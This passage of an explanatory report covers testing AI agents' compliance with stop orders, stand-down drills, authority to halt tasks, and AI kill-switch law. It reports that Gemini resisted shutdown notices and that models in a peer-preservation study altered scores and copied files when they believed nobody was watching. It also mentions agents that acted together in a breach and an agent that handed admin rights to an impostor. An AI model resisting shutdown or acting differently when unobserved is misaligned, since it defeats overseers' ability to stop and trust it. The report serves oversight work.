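To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean trials. For 0.1%, she needs about 3,000. In general, n clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. DeepMind's 1,000 clean runs therefore put the limit at about 0.3%, and BlueDot's 100 put it at about 3%, each only for the model and wording tested.

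If one of her 300 trials fails, she can't discard it and run one more. She would need about 470 trials in total, with no other failures, to show a failure rate below 1%. If she changes the instructions to fix the fault, she has to start the count again.

Choosing the best of several wordings can also make the chosen one look more reliable than it is. Suppose a tester tries five wordings 20 times each, and each wording really fails 10% of the time. The chance that at least one passes all 20 trials is 48%, so she should retest the winner on new trials. DeepMind had a similar concern about its clarified instructions because it had adjusted them while watching Gemini, so it tried them on two other models.

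The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions she tested. Two wordings, two sources, three times of night and a choice of one agent or several make 24 combinations. If she spreads 288 trials evenly over them and sees no failures, the average failure rate across the combinations is probably below about 1%. But each combination gets only 12 trials, so the rate in any one of them could be as high as 22%. Testing each combination to the 1% standard would take about 7,200 trials in total. She could reduce that to 1,800 by fixing the wording and the source in the harness, which leaves six combinations.

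Full-length trials are slow because a stop at half past five comes after seven and a half hours of work. Zou and colleagues replayed a recorded run up to a chosen point and let the agent continue from there. The manager could save one run at half past five and restart it 300 times. But if that night's summary happened to keep her stop instruction, all 300 restarts would have it too. Restarting 15 times from each of 20 nights would be better, but would still test only 20 summaries. If all 20 kept the instruction, the chance of losing it on another night could still be as high as 14%.

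### Agents that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in trials as in real work. An agent may notice that the customers are invented or that no emails go out, and then act differently.

Suspecting a test can make an agent more or less likely to stop. DeepMind found that in 33% of non-compliant runs in the original setup, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. When Gemini was instructed in advance to comply, fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of those included such doubts. A model that treats the notice as a puzzle may try to get round it, and the test would then overstate how often the model resists a real stop. However, without the same figures for compliant runs, these percentages can't show that suspicion caused the resistance.

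The peer-preservation study found the opposite pattern. Some models graded accurately when they believed people were watching, but altered scores or copied files when they believed nobody was. A test would understate the danger if such a model recognised it as a test.

Suppose the manager has 300 clean trials, but in 270 of them the agent writes in its reasoning that this may be a test. If she counts only the other 30, her upper limit rises from 1% to about 10%. Even that may be too low, because an agent can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

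She can make the trials more realistic with old customer records and a mail server that accepts emails without delivering them. She can also stop real runs without warning. This does little harm in the merge task, because the harness leaves every pair in a safe state and the remaining duplicates can wait. One surprise stop a week for a year, without a failure, would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 6%. Reaching 1% would take almost six years, and the model would change long before then. Real stops are therefore most useful as a check on the trials. If the agent stopped in all 300 trials but fails to stop in two of the first ten real runs, the trials were unrealistic.

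### Stand-down drills

A stop test can also cover the whole system, including the harness and the credentials. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach its systems and have stopped all activity. The article argues that agents should get no access until they pass, and that organisations should test them together. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents acted together.

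Testing one agent at a time would overstate the reliability of a team even if the agents never influenced each other. Suppose the merge agent and its eight helpers each stop 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all nine stop is 0.99⁹, or 91%, so about one drill in 12 would leave at least one agent running. If the failures share a cause, such as a stop signal that never leaves the harness, fewer drills would fail, but each failure would leave all nine running. Only a drill with the full team can show whether the failures are independent or shared.

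For the merge task, a drill could work as follows:

1. The manager starts all nine agents on a copy of the database and lists every process, credential and scheduled job they can use.
2. At a time the agents can't predict, the person on call orders a stop from the phone or computer they would use at night.
3. For ten seconds, the harness only asks the agents to stop, and it records what each one does. It then cuts off their tools.
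4. The manager tries each of the agents' credentials. The database and the mail server should refuse them all.
5. For the next hour, she watches the database, the email queue and the list of processes for any activity from the run.
6. She checks that every pair is in a safe state and that nothing restarts the run without her permission.

The ten-second wait in the third step lets her distinguish agents that stop on their own from those the harness has to stop. If the harness cut the agents off immediately, every drill would appear to succeed, and she would never learn that six of the nine would have carried on.

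The hour of watching is meant to catch orphaned work, such as a script that a helper started, and scheduled jobs that could start a new helper at the next full hour. The manager should watch the systems the agents change as well as the harness's status page, because Khan found that a framework can report a stop before it has happened.

No number of drills can make her certain that the team will stop, so "no access until it passes" needs to specify how many clean drills count as passing. She could let the agents read records after 20 clean drills, when the failure rate might still be as high as 14%, and allow deletions only after 300. She would return to the first stage if the team got a new model, a new tool or a longer list of helpers.

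## Who may stop an AI task, and what the rules require

Someone must have the right, the means and a reason to stop a task. A stop mechanism can pass every drill and still go unused when it is needed. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue.

### Why people leave a working stop alone

The person who sees a danger often has no right to act on it. Perez explains that in American chemical plants, federal rules leave emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while other workers may only refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. In the merge task, a night support clerk may be the first to read an angry reply from a customer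 but has no access to the Stop button.

Having the right to stop a task doesn't always mean someone will stop it when they should. Pilots, for example, must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

Control of the task may also be split. The manager's company runs the harness and the database, another firm runs the model, a third sends the emails, and the finance department runs the invoicing program. Suppose a complete stop needs one person from each of the four, and each person has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes at 3 a.m. The chance that all four answer is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the manager arranges in advance for one person on call to be able to suspend the company's accounts with both firms and delay the invoices, only that person has to answer, and the chance is 80%. If a second person on call can do the same, the chance that at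 least one of them answers is 96%.

Finally, stopping a task may hurt the person who decides whether to stop it. For the company, pausing the run at half past three was worthwhile if the alarm had more than a 2.5% chance of being real. But suppose a false stop costs the man on call the equivalent of $200 in lost sleep and awkward explanations, while ignoring a real fault costs him only $500, because the manager answers for the rest. He is then better off waiting unless the alarm has at least a 29% chance of being real. If the company promises never to hold an honest stop against him, and a false stop then costs him only $10, he will pause the run when that chance is about 2%.

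### Roles in the merge task

Pausing the run does little harm and restarting it can do a lot, so the manager should let many people pause it and very few restart it.

| Who | What they may do without asking |
|---|---|
| The agent | Pause itself, but never resume |
| Night support clerks | Pause the run |
| Person on call | End the run, revoke its credentials, and hold emails and invoices until 8 a.m. |
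| Database administrator | Undo merges after a stop |
| Head of finance | Release the invoices |
| Data manager | Restart the run once she knows the cause |

Letting the clerks pause the run will produce some false stops. Suppose the task runs every night, and each of ten clerks wrongly pauses it once a year, on average halfway through. At 12.5 cents a pair, these pauses cost up to $2,500 a year. A clerk who catches the midnight fault at 12:30 instead of 6:00 a.m. prevents 275 wrong merges, which would cost $13,750 to undo. Letting the clerks pause the run therefore pays for itself if they catch one such fault every five years.

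When more people have authority, an impostor has more people to imitate. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. The clerks should therefore pause the run through their own work logins, and the harness should check those logins instead of leaving the agent to judge who is asking.

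### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports, then judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

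| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The means to stop existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or require their use | 506 |
| Someone would first have had to build the technology | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents (80%), although somebody could have used a stop in 340 of them. The other 632 had no usable stop, and four times in five the missing element was a legal one. When something did stop a system, it was usually an institution, such as a company withdrawing its product (76 incidents) or a government agency issuing an order (58). Automatic cut-offs inside the system stopped it in only 32 incidents.

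The pattern reverses for agents. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with limited human supervision. In the 35 incidents where such a system could not be stopped, the gap was technical in 30 and legal in only 5. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The study is therefore of little use to the manager for overnight database work.

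Its classifications are also uncertain. In about 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop was possible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed in advance, which decided most of the doubtful cases against his own argument. He also re-examined 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

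The finding about legal gaps is the least secure. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks those cases lacked a reliable filter could reclassify all 331 as technical, which would lower the legal share from 80% to 28%. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice.

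The 80% figure also needs careful interpretation. Some harms happen in an instant, such as the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, and Perez doesn't count a product's later withdrawal as a stop. Stops that worked so well that nobody reported them also tend to be missing from the database.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known stop requirement. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must let the person overseeing the system interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, a deployer (an organisation that uses such a system) must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions.

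These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Merging duplicate customer records is probably not a high-risk use, so the duties may never apply to the manager.

Perez finds several gaps in the Act. It doesn't define a safe state, gives no public authority the power to use the Article 14 button, and doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. The duty to act can also shift away from the party best able to act, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, while the firm that trained the model and still runs it only has to cooperate. Separately, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall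 a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers whether the model is on the market and doesn't extend to stopping a particular task.

In the United States, no AI-specific law lets an authority halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would create such a power. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* sets out how it would work:

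1. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that offer them as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from them.
2. These companies must keep the ability to stop new requests, block accounts, disable individual capabilities, reduce computing power and shut the model down.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order after a serious incident, for example if a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, or if unintended conduct causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
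4. The order has to be proportionate, and the company carries it out itself. It must then preserve the model and its records and confirm that it has complied.

On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, and the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

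State laws currently deal with reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, as does New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to interrupt the model.

Some Asian laws go further. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, since no particular agency is responsible. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system when a serious incident occurs, and lets the authorities demand a suspension.

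### Guidance on the agent and on its effects

Most guidance is about controlling the system, not undoing what it has already done. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system. The OECD's AI principles call for systems that people can override, repair and decommission safely. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, suggests a rollback plan and a way to turn features off. However, if the merge agent has already combined two customers' records, restoring yesterday's version of the agent doesn't separate them.

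The emergency cut-offs in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's August guidance can prevent new effects, but they don't recall an email.

The AI Kill Switch Act would preserve evidence after a shutdown, and it could require developers to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. It has no procedure for finding and reversing what an agent did in other people's systems.

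Perez's own proposals deal with effects most directly. For some actions, he wants the law to require a delay between the instruction and the point when the action can't be undone. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a database would keep deleted records recoverable. He would also have institutions keep copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them, and would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is off. The manager can adopt the delay and the copies without waiting for a law, by holding the emails until morning and saving both records before each merge.

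### The case against a universal switch

A single switch for a whole model would also stop people who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July. Suppose a model is running 100,000 tasks when an authority shuts it down because of one of them, and 1% of the tasks are at a point where stopping abruptly does harm, such as between a merge and a deletion in the merge task. The shutdown would leave 1,000 tasks in an unsafe state, while suspending the account responsible would leave at most one.

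Supporters of the House bill can answer that it allows this kind of narrower order. That is a good answer if the company has already built and tested the narrower controls, but the company under the June order had not.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power than to resolve an emergency with it. He adds that companies may do only what the rule demands instead of competing on safety. The bill lets a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to court, but the company must obey the order in the meantime, and the order has no time limit. Perez would require the authority to give reasons for such an order, which would expire unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. A central switch would also need strong protection from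 criminals, because limits on officials don't stop them. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

A provider also can't switch off copies of a model that it doesn't run. If someone copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) onto other machines, the copy keeps working after the provider shuts down its own service. Regulators can't easily check that copies have been deleted. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete models trained on its users' pictures, it relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so.

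One proposal is to build the control into processors, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their permission to run. This could stop copies running on these processors, but not copies on older ones. It would also give whoever renews the permission power over every user of the hardware, which makes the worry about misuse more serious.

The government also has to know which company to order to use the switch. From 11 to 20 July it wouldn't have known, because nobody had connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports haven't been enough. He wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, more insight into how companies use AI internally, and a government response prepared before the next major incident. These measures partly answer Thierer's objection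 that a government couldn't act in time, but only if the company has noticed that its agents are involved.
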